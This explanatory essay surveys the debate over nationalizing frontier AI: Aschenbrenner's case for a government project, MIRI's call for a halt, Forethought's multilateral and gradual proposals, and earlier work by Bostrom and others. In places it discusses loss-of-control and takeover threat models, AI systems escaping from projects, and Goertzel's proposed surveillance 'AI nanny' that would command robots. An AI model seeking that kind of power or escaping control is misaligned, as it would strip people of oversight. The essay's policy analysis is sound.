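# How AI safety researchers and organizations divide on nationalizing frontier AI

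## What does nationalizing frontier AI mean, and what are the main positions?

Nationalizing frontier AI would mean a state taking ownership or full operational control of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Neither the United States nor China has done so. In the United States, private firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still build these systems, while the government tests their models, buys their services and sometimes intervenes.

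For years the idea circulated mostly among AI safety researchers and professional scenario writers. It reached Washington in 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites that recommendation as a sign that the government may seek greater control over AI development. By June 2026, President Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders had each floated partial public ownership of AI companies, Fortune (2026) reported, and Alex Karp, CEO of the defense software company Palantir, was telling other technology executives to expect nationalization.

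People who fear a catastrophe from AI are on every side of the debate over nationalizing frontier AI. Some think a government project is the only sane way to build superintelligence, while others think such a project is one of the more likely ways to lose control of superintelligence.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one by 2026. The leading companies say they are aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes it as an AI that could do the job of any human who works remotely. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Most of the debate over nationalization is about superintelligence.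 A government might accept private ownership of an AI that does remote work very well, but object to private ownership of one that can plan better than its generals.

An intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research, could lead quickly from AGI to superintelligence. Barnett and Scher distinguish a version that needs only better software, and so could run on existing chips, from feedback loops that involve chip design, chip production or the wider economy. Governance researchers worry most about the software version because nobody has to build a factory first and a government might have little time to react.

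Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does not specify whether the intentions that count are those of a developer, a user, a particular community or a whole society. This matters when a state is in charge, because a system that follows the government's orders perfectly could still serve citizens badly.

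A bad enough alignment failure leads to loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, think this is the default result of building superintelligence soon and would probably mean human extinction. Many others in the field are less pessimistic. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson put the probability of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

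The two obvious things for governments to control are compute and model weights. Compute, meaning the specialized chips and data centers used to train and run AI models, is comparatively easy to find and ration because it is expensive and bulky. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are harder to control because anyone who copies them has the model. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that without government help, private companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. Some state involvement therefore looks likely even without nationalization.

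### Three choices inside one word

The term "nationalization" conflates three choices: who owns or commands the work, how many projects there are, and how many countries take part. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 analysis in The Cairo Review, argues that the word obscures as much as it clarifies. It focuses instead on who has custody of a model, who may release it, and who has the final say over its use. The three choices are easiest to distinguish by starting with the situation in the United States in mid-2026 and changing one thing at a time.

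At that point several private labs competed in one country under state supervision. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day process for labs to give the government access to new models before release, and it required no license. Around the same time, the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had already judged ready for the public. Officials therefore had some control over a product the state did not own. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War earlier that year was also about who decides, and hardly about ownership.

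A government can also own part of an AI company without controlling it. A public stake would give taxpayers a share of the company's value, but a minority shareholder does not normally choose which models a lab trains or when it releases them. People who dislike state control still have reason to worry about such stakes. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization usually begins with equity, subsidies and dependence on government contracts, long before anyone seizes a company.

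Another possibility is to merge the labs without changing who owns them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts roughly this in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The labs, the big cloud companies and the government would form a joint venture, perhaps through defense contracts like those held by Boeing and Lockheed Martin, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. This could involve literal nationalization but wouldn't have to. Aschenbrenner points out that private firms make parts for American nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one, so this arrangement would leave far more in private hands than is usual for weapons of mass destruction.

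Hastings-Woodhouse describes a more coercive way to reach the same outcome. The 1950 Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defense contracts and control the distribution of essential materials. A government that used those powers to corner the supply of compute could in effect ban frontier training outside its own project, without any transfer of ownership. It is uncertain whether it could do this without approval from Congress or the courts.

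Either route ends in a centralized project, a single project that replaces competing frontier developers in one country or bloc, whoever owns it. Hadshar and Davidson say that heavy government involvement need not lead to centralization, since the state can also work with several firms through contracts and partnerships. Rising training costs might reduce the number of developers without government action, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that costs alone would leave only one. If revenue from AGI were more than double the cost of training it, two developers could split the revenue and both still cover their costs. They also sketch an in-between design in which a central project does only the initial training and safety testing, then shares models close to the frontier with private companies, which adapt them and sell access.

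Finally, some proposals include allies. Aschenbrenner suggests an AI agreement with Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries, similar to the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which the United States and Britain pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against others without each other's consent. A multilateral project, which several states own or govern together, would reduce American control further. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues for such a project, modeled on Intelsat, the satellite organization that governments set up jointly in the 1960s.

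An international halt is an agreement among states to stop development toward superintelligence, with verification that they comply. In the same scheme, it sets the number of projects at zero and requires the most countries to cooperate.

### The positions

Barnett and Scher list four catastrophes that any plan must avoid: loss of control, misuse by terrorists or other reckless actors, war between great powers, and the lasting entrenchment of a bad regime. They rate a US national project as low-risk for misuse and high-risk for the other three. Someone who worries mainly about misuse, or who thinks the most likely bad regime is a foreign dictatorship, could accept most of their analysis and still support the project.

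Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is concerned above all with foreign dictatorship. The company argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, especially the Chinese Communist Party, because AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on a new scale and shift the balance of power among nations. This is a version of the entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies gains and keeps a clear advantage in powerful AI. Anthropic has a stake in this argument, since it would be one of the firms in the lead. Adam Thierer, who writes from outside the AI safety field, worries about government at home. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he rejects both outright state ownership and a softer form through equity stakes.

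| Position | Main fear | Proposal | Known holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-led national project | A rival state steals or builds superintelligence first, or a private chief executive commands it | Bring the leading labs into one secure project under a government chain of command | Aschenbrenner (Situational Awareness) |
| Democratic coalition led by private labs | Authoritarian governments use advanced AI for repression and conquest | Keep development in companies while the United States and its allies protect their lead | Anthropic |
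| International halt | Loss of control, probably ending in extinction | Build the means to stop frontier AI worldwide, then stop it, possibly for decades | Barnett and Scher at MIRI |
| Multilateral project | The country in front slides into dictatorship | Give one project, governed by several states, a monopoly on developing AGI | MacAskill (Forethought) |
| Gradual state control | Unregulated labs racing each other, or a single project with too much power | Keep several private labs and tighten state rules on security, testing and release | Hadshar and Davidson (Forethought) come close to it |
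| Opposition to state control | Political control of a general-purpose technology | Leave the labs private and refuse state equity as well as state ownership | Thierer (R Street Institute) |

Few people fit neatly into one row. Aschenbrenner wants a national project, a coalition of democracies, and an offer to share peaceful benefits with countries that give up their own superintelligence programs. Barnett and Scher call a US national project reckless, but they note that some of the groundwork for it, such as securing model weights and restricting chip exports, would also help enforce a halt. A centralized project might also make a domestic halt simpler, because there would be fewer developers to coordinate.

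MacAskill disagrees with Hadshar and Davidson, although all three publish with Forethought and fear dictatorship. MacAskill favors a monopoly overseen by many governments. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess, which they hold with little confidence, is that centralizing Western AI development would probably do net harm, because competing labs check each other's power. Neither view is Forethought's firm position. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of Forethought's work on a joint project as unfinished research that the organization does not currently plan to continue.

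Some people want nationalization for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that if the two companies fail financially, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. They want the technology to benefit the public, and they propose nationalizing after a market collapse, whereas Aschenbrenner has runaway success in mind.

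Forecasts cause more confusion than the overlaps do, because readers can mistake them for endorsements. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a centralized project is likely or desirable, and only asks how to make one safer. The Cairo Review's analysis treats a staged growth of state control over private labs as the most plausible American path, but doesn't endorse it. Barnett and Scher think the US government may well pursue a national project, but wish it wouldn't. Aschenbrenner says the main claim of *IV. The Project* is descriptive, but the chapter also argues at length that the project is the only sane option.

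A forecast of state control can also turn into a recommendation for it. Aschenbrenner argues that if a government project is inevitable, it is better to start early than to have a late, chaotic start. Hadshar and Davidson accept this reasoning but dispute that a government project is inevitable. They say governments will surely want to be involved, but that this doesn't settle how many projects there will be. Expecting state control doesn't commit a reader to supporting it, or to a particular form of it.

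The camps divide mainly over four questions: how soon superintelligence might arrive, how hard alignment is, how far people can trust a government with such a system, and whether the United States and China are in a race to build it.

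## What did AI risk researchers think of state projects before 2023?

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, only a small community wrote about catastrophic risk from AI. Several of its members expected governments to take over the most promising projects eventually, but hardly any recommended it. They mostly treated state control as something that would happen to AI developers, and thought a sensible plan would have to work despite it. Much of the work came from MIRI, which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, and from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed.

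### Why they expected governments to step in

Shulman and Armstrong (2011), in a short paper on AI arms races, argued that a state expecting superintelligence would have a motive to control it beyond the ordinary military uses of AI. Better drones don't much disturb the balance between great powers, because a state that lags slightly can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. An intelligence explosion, by contrast, would speed up the invention of all other technologies. A government might therefore launch an "AI Manhattan Project" to get sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years, and use that time to set off the explosion. Rivals who started only months behind could end up many generations behind in technology, and the leader might be able to disarm even a nuclear power safely.

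Leads of that length are historically normal. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that the first five nuclear powers first tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had formally taken part in it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted, including the fission bomb, the satellite and the intercontinental missile, and found that the runner-up trailed by between one month and five years.

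Bostrom then explained why such a gap might give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological superiority to overpower all rivals. In his example, a project takes nine months to go from human-level AI to AI that contributes more to its own improvement than all outside researchers do, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader finishes, a rival that started six months later is still three months from the point where its own AI does most of the improving. The leader could then disable the rival's project and make its own position permanent. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on progress speeding up sharply near the end. But a government that accepted the reasoning would find it hard to let a company keep a six-month lead.

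Bostrom guessed that intelligence agencies weren't looking hard for promising AI projects because nearly everyone thought superintelligence was remote. He thought that if prestigious scientists came to believe it was close, the agencies would probably start monitoring the relevant researchers, and the state could promptly nationalize any project that made enough progress. Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, quotes this passage and calls it politically naive, partly because Bostrom seems to assume that technology firms weren't already tied to the national security state. Carrigan has a point, since the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was funding a lot of public AI research at the time.

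The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013, last updated 2016) predicts more firmly that the US military would at some point confiscate the leading project from Google or Facebook, unless the military was already secretly ahead. The essay describes the US government as slow and clumsy with computers in general, but points out that it built the atomic bomb and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, when it really tried. It also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expected governments to put more resources into superhuman AI than any private company could once they took it seriously. A project might escape confiscation if its AI improved too suddenly for anyone to react, if its developers stayed hidden, or if they moved to a country that would protect them.

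Paul Christiano, who later led alignment research at OpenAI, reached a similar view from economics. He was commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, in a discussion of whether a team with a billion-dollar budget could outcompete the world. Christiano noted that even a thousandfold rise in productivity would leave such a team smaller than the world's militaries. He thought somebody was much more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start seizing everyone else's. His main exception, like the Center on Long-Term Risk's, was a very fast and unexpected jump in capability.

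### What they feared from a state in charge

These writers expected a state takeover but weren't comfortable with it. Shulman and Armstrong saw an accident as the most serious danger, because it could cause human extinction. Everyone would share the risk of an AI disaster, while the benefits of finishing first would go mainly to the winner, so each state would have a reason to trade safety for speed. For example, a state could use more computing power to run AIs faster or in greater numbers, but at some point humans could no longer supervise them in detail. The states most optimistic about the risks would also be the most likely to take the lead. Armstrong, Shulman and Bostrom later modeled this worry formally in *Racing to the Precipice*.

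Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable. Nobody therefore had to decide whether to give up the bomb to avoid a serious risk of extinction. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that the episode tells us relatively little about whether officials would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a global catastrophe.

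They also feared that if the project worked, a country could monopolize an intelligence explosion and entrench itself permanently, possibly as a totalitarian state. The Center on Long-Term Risk also worried that governments might botch the work because they didn't understand the dangers, or might use AI and robots for totalitarian purposes. It expected hostility between countries to make both outcomes more likely.

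For MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), the researcher Jonah Sinick looked for past events that resembled the arrival of AGI in six ways. The ideal case would be a threat that arrived at a somewhat unpredictable time, that the world had little experience with, and that required careful preparation and difficult global coordination. Policymakers would also have strong personal reasons to address it, and failure would be a global disaster.

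Most of the cases Sinick considered were poor comparisons for AI. Climate change, for example, mainly threatens poor people in poor countries, so policymakers have much less at stake personally than they would with AI. Sinick found the 2008 financial crisis more instructive because policymakers failed to prevent it even though it hurt a broad range of people, apparently including many in positions of power. Key officials had been overconfident and had dismissed unlikely disasters, and some risks went unaddressed because no agency was responsible for them. Sinick called this a "small but significant" challenge to the view that policymakers would handle AI well.

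The evidence is thin, because MIRI looked at only a few cases before publishing and said it couldn't draw confident conclusions, and Sinick's account of the financial crisis rested on a single book. One case might point the other way, since governments may have been surprisingly quick to deal with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Still, the failure Sinick described in the 2008 crisis would be a problem for any state project, because a government can own the leading lab and still have nobody responsible for stopping a dangerous training run.

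### Whether states could agree on limits

An agreement between states looked like the natural way to prevent a dangerous race between them. Carl Shulman had already examined the idea in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009). Several authors had called for regulation to slow AI down, and their critics replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, sometimes citing the failures of nuclear nonproliferation. Shulman asked how far the comparison with nuclear weapons held.

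In the 2011 paper, Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder. They reasoned that one more nuclear power is tolerable because deterrence is fairly stable, whereas one state with an intelligence explosion endangers every other state, through either an accident or conquest. Control would be harder because a bomb needs rare materials and large specialized equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computing hardware. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor scientists and computers throughout each country. Punishment might also come too late, because a state that cheated successfully could become strong enough to ignore sanctions. And a ban would mean giving up large economic gains from ordinary AI to avert a distant danger that no one had seen.

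The Center on Long-Term Risk was hardly more hopeful about treaties. It cited the arms control scholar Ted Greenwood, who found in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to pursue. The essay still supported work on verification and stronger international institutions. It suggested that the best hope might be a unified world government, which could prevent arms races between countries just as the US government's monopoly on military development prevents one within the United States.

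Others wanted AI to do the enforcing. Shulman and Armstrong suggested that early AI systems, if they caused no catastrophe, might give some powers enough of an advantage to impose safety rules on everyone else. The AI developer Ben Goertzel went much further in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He proposed a system somewhat smarter than people, connected to worldwide surveillance and in command of a huge number of robots. It would block dangerous technologies while humanity worked out how to build something better, and would hand over power within 200 years.

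Critics told Goertzel that this would require a world government, and he agreed, "sort of". He thought that either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they did in 2011, or some party would have to install the nanny without others' consent, and he found both conceivable. The second route is close to a coup against the whole world, and he spent little time on who might carry it out. He had little faith in the alternative of regulation by government agencies, which he considered slow and unsophisticated. He also expected China and Russia to treat a unilateral American halt as an opportunity.

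In *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (2015), the Oxford researcher Daniel Dewey explained why partial measures might not be enough. If every AI project carries some risk of a catastrophic takeoff, humanity's chance of survival shrinks with each new project. With an independent 5 percent risk per project, that chance is about 60 percent after ten projects and 36 percent after twenty. A government that nationalizes one careless lab therefore gains little unless its project also prevents further risky projects.

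Dewey named four kinds of strategy that could plausibly do this: international coordination, a sovereign AI that acts on its own authority, a project that uses AI to gain the power to stop others, and some other decisive technological advantage. He assumed that any plan would have to work even if governments got involved, including through nationalized projects, but he saw governments as potential allies with the means and the incentive to reduce the risk. Of the works discussed here, Dewey's perhaps comes closest to giving the state a specific role.

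Bostrom wanted competing projects to collaborate, partly because rivals in a race can't share what they learn about controlling AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk replied that rivals don't share what they learn about making AI more capable either. Secrecy makes the whole field less safe but also slows it, and the net effect is unclear.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The wording doesn't limit the promise to private companies, so it could cover a government project. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, and it would presumably decide whether a rival was safe enough to assist.

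In the same year, the Future of Humanity Institute published a research agenda for AI governance by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. It covered the technology, the politics around it and the institutions an ideal system would have. Dafoe worried about a race that sacrificed safety, and about AI strengthening totalitarian governments. He treated the behavior of states as a subject for research and did not call for a national project.

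### Why nationalization had so few advocates

The simplest reason is that there was little to nationalize. In 2011, no AGI project was clearly in the lead, so Congress would have had no obvious one to take over. Shulman and Armstrong assumed that human-level AI would arrive sometime this century. Goertzel thought his "AI nanny" might take a couple of decades if people focused hard on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk wanted governments to start thinking about the problem decades before strong AI became feasible.

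Many of these writers also thought the decisive project could be small. Bostrom wrote that AI research "requires only a personal computer", and that people could do some of the theory with pen and paper. He thought agencies could watch the few best-funded projects easily enough, but that preventing all unauthorized work would require much broader surveillance, although it wouldn't be too hard to identify most of the capable people with a serious interest in AGI. A main question in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) was whether MIRI should focus on building its own safe AI, perhaps with a partner, instead of producing research for others to use. If an organization as small as MIRI had a real chance of building AGI, getting careful people to build it first would look more promising than handing the problem to a government, and seizing one lab wouldn't stop the others.

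The last reason was fear of drawing attention. The philosopher David Chalmers had asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the military might try to prevent an intelligence explosion. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first, which was an alarming answer for anyone worried about a race. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay relayed a friend's argument that publicizing AI arms races might make governments start one earlier, leaving less time for safety work.

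The author took this seriously but thought the danger was modest. Popular films had already made powerful AI familiar, and governments could hardly design verification measures for a technology they knew nothing about. Early warning might also help cooperation by giving states time to negotiate before any of them fell far behind. The author added that a race between governments could easily be better than a "Wild West" race among a dozen private developers, and that governments might ban private development once they recognized the problem. This is roughly the closest the essay comes to arguing for state control.

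People who thought it was dangerous to suggest a Manhattan Project for AI had a good reason not to publish the idea, so the shortage of written advocacy is only weak evidence that AI risk researchers opposed it.

### What later events changed

The assumption that AI would come from a small, hidden project was the first to fail, because frontier AI turned out to need enormous data centers. *Soft Nationalization*, an analysis of how the US government might control the labs, describes an industry with over $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. Bostrom had written in 2014 that the first human-level AI might come from a large project with costly supercomputers. But much of the earlier thinking about monitoring was based on personal computers. A government that can see and ration the hardware has options that Shulman and Armstrong thought it would lack.

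Keeping quiet also stopped making sense, because recommending a national project would no longer alert the military to something it had overlooked. In March 2026, six senators wrote to leading AI companies about the Pentagon's use of their systems (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's AI, including for surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had designated the company a supply chain risk after the two sides fell out.

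Distrust of government competence has held up much better, because bigger data centers don't make officials more competent. Bostrom's prediction was partly right. Prominent scientists have said that superintelligence might be near, and governments have started to watch the leading labs, but the prompt nationalizations he thought possible have not happened.

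## Why do some want a government to lead the development of superintelligence?

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the most detailed argument for a government project. Aschenbrenner says he believes in the private sector and would almost never recommend heavy government involvement in an industry, but that he changed his mind after joining an AI lab. He argues that superintelligence will be a decisive military technology, that private labs can't stop a hostile state from stealing it, that no chief executive should command it, and that only a government can manage the dangerous period when it arrives.

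Aschenbrenner presents all this mainly as a forecast. He thinks governments ignore exponential trends and then act suddenly. In late February 2020, as Covid spread, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects Washington to start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether it needs a Manhattan Project for AGI, and he expects the project to be running sometime between late 2026 and 2028. He thinks the government will set it up more through defense contracts than by seizing companies. He wants the Senate to confirm the project's key officials, because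 neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the original Manhattan Project.

### A weapon that a spy could copy

Aschenbrenner's military premise is close to Bostrom's argument about decisive strategic advantage, with more detail about the weapons. He thinks that hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI could do ten years of algorithms research in one year, and that the resulting superintelligence would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Better sensors might find the quietest nuclear submarines, and swarms of tiny drones might disable an enemy's missiles before launch. A two-year lead would then mean complete dominance. He expects the whole American arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s.

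But armies depend on many technologies that never had a Manhattan Project, such as electricity, steel, jet engines and computing, and private firms supply most of these. Governments usually leave most of the supply chain open and guard the last few steps, in which ordinary inputs become a weapon. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state oversees so much of the process. If AI is more like electricity, a general input that is useful to an army only in combination with its own tools and data, then the Pentagon can keep its applications secret and buy the AI itself from companies. The essay gives some support to this view. It describes the models of 2024 as "hobbled" and notes that GPT-4 could solve only about 2 percent of a set of real software problems, compared with 14 to 23 percent for Devin, a product that gives a model extra tools.

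Unlike electricity, an AI that can do AI research could invent its own tools, and whoever had a copy could use it to make a better AI. The comparison with electricity therefore fits today's models better than superintelligence, which may be part of why no government has taken over a lab yet. Even so, this difference only justifies strict control of the few most capable systems, not taking over the data centers, the chip supply and all the ordinary models as well.

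Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of theft alone is enough to require a government project. Spies could steal model weights and the research ideas that make training more efficient. He worries most that China will steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, because it could then start its own explosion even if it had been far behind. He thinks the research ideas need protection even sooner, because they could be worth as much as having ten or a hundred times more computing power.

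His evidence that labs are careless was good in 2024. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any lab, rated itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 gives some chance against the most capable states. A Google employee had stolen AI code by pasting it into the Notes app on a company laptop and exporting it as a PDF. He has much weaker evidence that only a government could fix the problem, mainly an estimate by one unnamed security expert. The expert thought that China could probably still steal a lab's weights even if the lab did everything a private company can do, and that getting the probability below 10 percent would take something close to a government project.

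The government has also lost many secrets. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. He admits that its record is imperfect, but he argues that only the state has the necessary powers and experience, such as intensive vetting, prison for leakers, and the National Security Agency's knowledge of how other states attack. That seems right, but the state could lend much of this to private labs without merging them. Once researchers work in guarded rooms with limited freedom to leave, however, such labs may differ little from a government project, and he says the project could be nominally private.

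In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms are helping to supply the training data. This fits the claim that China can compete by taking American work. But developers can extract capabilities without a break-in, by collecting a model's answers and training their own model on them. A guarded research site wouldn't stop this while companies kept selling access to the same models. A project that kept its best models off the market would stop most of it, but would give up the revenue that currently pays for frontier AI.

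### Command in a crisis

A company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and Aschenbrenner points out that its chief executive wouldn't need the employees' help, because AI would already be doing most of their work. He compares private control of superintelligence to giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal. He says the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, but courts, laws and norms that have lasted for centuries prevent this, including the norm that generals refuse illegal orders. The special governance structures of AI labs, by contrast, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and took him back within days.

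But automation would weaken the checks on a president too. A robot army built to obey would carry out illegal orders that a general could refuse. Aschenbrenner describes this danger in dictatorships, where AI police and soldiers could let a ruler govern without any risk of a coup or popular revolt. If American institutions work because thousands of people have to cooperate with an order, their long record is weaker evidence of how they would work in a government that no longer needs those people. Aschenbrenner suggests safeguards, including a role for Congress and a coalition of allies to act as a check, but he concedes that hardly anyone has worked out how checks and balances inside the project would function. So the argument is a strong reason to take unilateral command away from chief executives, but a weaker reason to give it to the White House.

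The last premise is that ordinary regulation, with its evaluations and slowly negotiated standards, couldn't keep up with an intelligence explosion. Officials might see ambiguous signs that the next model is unsafe and consider delaying its training by three months, just as they receive intelligence that China has stolen the current one. Aschenbrenner thinks that handling such decisions will be more like fighting a war. The government would also have to take on work that companies mostly lack the authority to do. It would have to use superintelligence to protect infrastructure against new kinds of hacking and to shut down dangerous AI systems that escape from other people's projects. It would also have to stop states such as North Korea, which already has a biological weapons program according to US assessments, from using the technology to make worse weapons.

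In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner supports a government-led project because he thinks leaving superintelligence to startups would be worse, though he isn't confident that a government would handle it well. He also hopes that the project would have a lead over China and could use part of that lead to work on safety.

People who want superintelligence stopped accept much of this argument. They agree that superintelligence may be only years away, that it matters enormously, and that the labs are not taking the risks seriously. But they doubt that anyone will be able to control it. In their view, a government project would need a large bureaucracy, in which many people would misunderstand the problem, to make scientific breakthroughs within a few years in a field that has moved slowly. Even a project that did everything right could fail, for example if superintelligence needed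 less computing power than expected and the government lost its monopoly. They also find it odd that a government that understood the danger well enough to run such a project safely would still choose to build superintelligence. Governments ban technologies fairly often, and a ban doesn't require anyone to solve alignment by a deadline.

Aschenbrenner answers that a treaty would be unstable because a state that broke it could gain a decisive advantage. His defenders add that a halt depends on persuading nearly everyone that the danger is extreme, whereas institutions already involved can learn and adjust. That argument will probably convince someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent, but not someone who puts it at 90 percent.

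### Does predicting the project bring it closer?

Deogin (2024) makes a different criticism, about the essay's effect on its readers. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that the supposedly descriptive claim helps create the dangerous world it describes. The argument uses securitization theory, from international relations. An issue becomes securitized when somebody with authority convinces an audience that it threatens the survival of something they care about, so that they accept measures they would normally refuse. For example, if air pollution from a coal plant near a border killed ten people a year in the neighboring country, nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant. If a missile killed five people, the country would seriously consider bombing the launch site. What counts as a security threat depends on how people have come to see it, and not only on the number of deaths.

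Deogin relies on the political scientist Nathan Sears's study of how great powers responded to threats to all of humanity, such as nuclear and biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer and climate change. Sears found that they failed to act when they treated the issue as a contest for national survival instead of a danger to everyone. For example, international control of atomic energy had some support at first, but an arms race followed instead. By Deogin's count, *Situational Awareness* mentions national security 31 times and humanity 6 times, and it mostly uses "existential" for things other than AI's risk to humanity, such as the race with China.

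The counts are weak evidence, since the series also has a whole chapter on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence. It's also hard to test whether an essay changed a state's behavior, and officials would surely notice a technology this powerful without one. But the criticism does show that calling the claim descriptive isn't a full defense, since the essay's advice to start early gives officials a reason to act on the forecast.

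Five months after the essay, a proposal much like it reached Congress. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners voted to approve, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI at the top of its 32 recommendations. It asked Congress to give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked Congress to have the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the Pentagon's ordering system, so that suppliers must fill those orders ahead of others. Neither request concerned safety. The report also gave a muddled definition of AGI, which had to be at least as good as humans in every area and also better than the sharpest human at every task.

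This plan was to fund companies rather than own them. Reuters reported that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to the others, told Axios (2025) that it would have to work through contracts, as the Apollo program and the original Manhattan Project had.

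Axios also asked about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken said the country would have to confront risks, but that most people would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese one. That answer doesn't address the danger that neither government would be in control. The program's whole purpose was to help win a race, but the evidence of a race was thin, since the full report of nearly 800 pages mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages that recommended building it.

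Congress has not created the program. In February 2025 the commissioners were still circulating the report, and lawmakers were busy with the budget, according to Axios. By August 2026 Kuiken was instead promoting a national data strategy, calling it "our most important recommendation" in a Reuters interview relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026)). That description may have referred only to a new study of Chinese data policy. The commission's next annual report, in November 2026, made 30 recommendations focused on AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

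### The forecasts in December 2026

When the essay came out, many critics questioned its dates. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) objected that its case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner's timeline has mostly held up since then. He expected models to beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and they now do so on a wide range of problems.

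Aschenbrenner's political forecasts look worse so far. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard from May 2026, Dubach found the essay more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Aschenbrenner expected the government to tighten security as the stakes became clear, but Dubach points to commercial deals and looser export controls. The labs haven't merged into a defense project, and no core team has moved to a secure site. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic both filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public.

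He also thought that a few American labs would pull far ahead if they kept their secrets, and that freely available models would trail by a couple of years. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders now put open and Chinese competitors only a few months behind (Schneier on Security). The labs may have leaked as much as he feared, as the House committee's finding about extraction suggests, or keeping a lead in AI may just be harder than he thought. Either way, a government project that began today would start with a much smaller lead than he had in mind.

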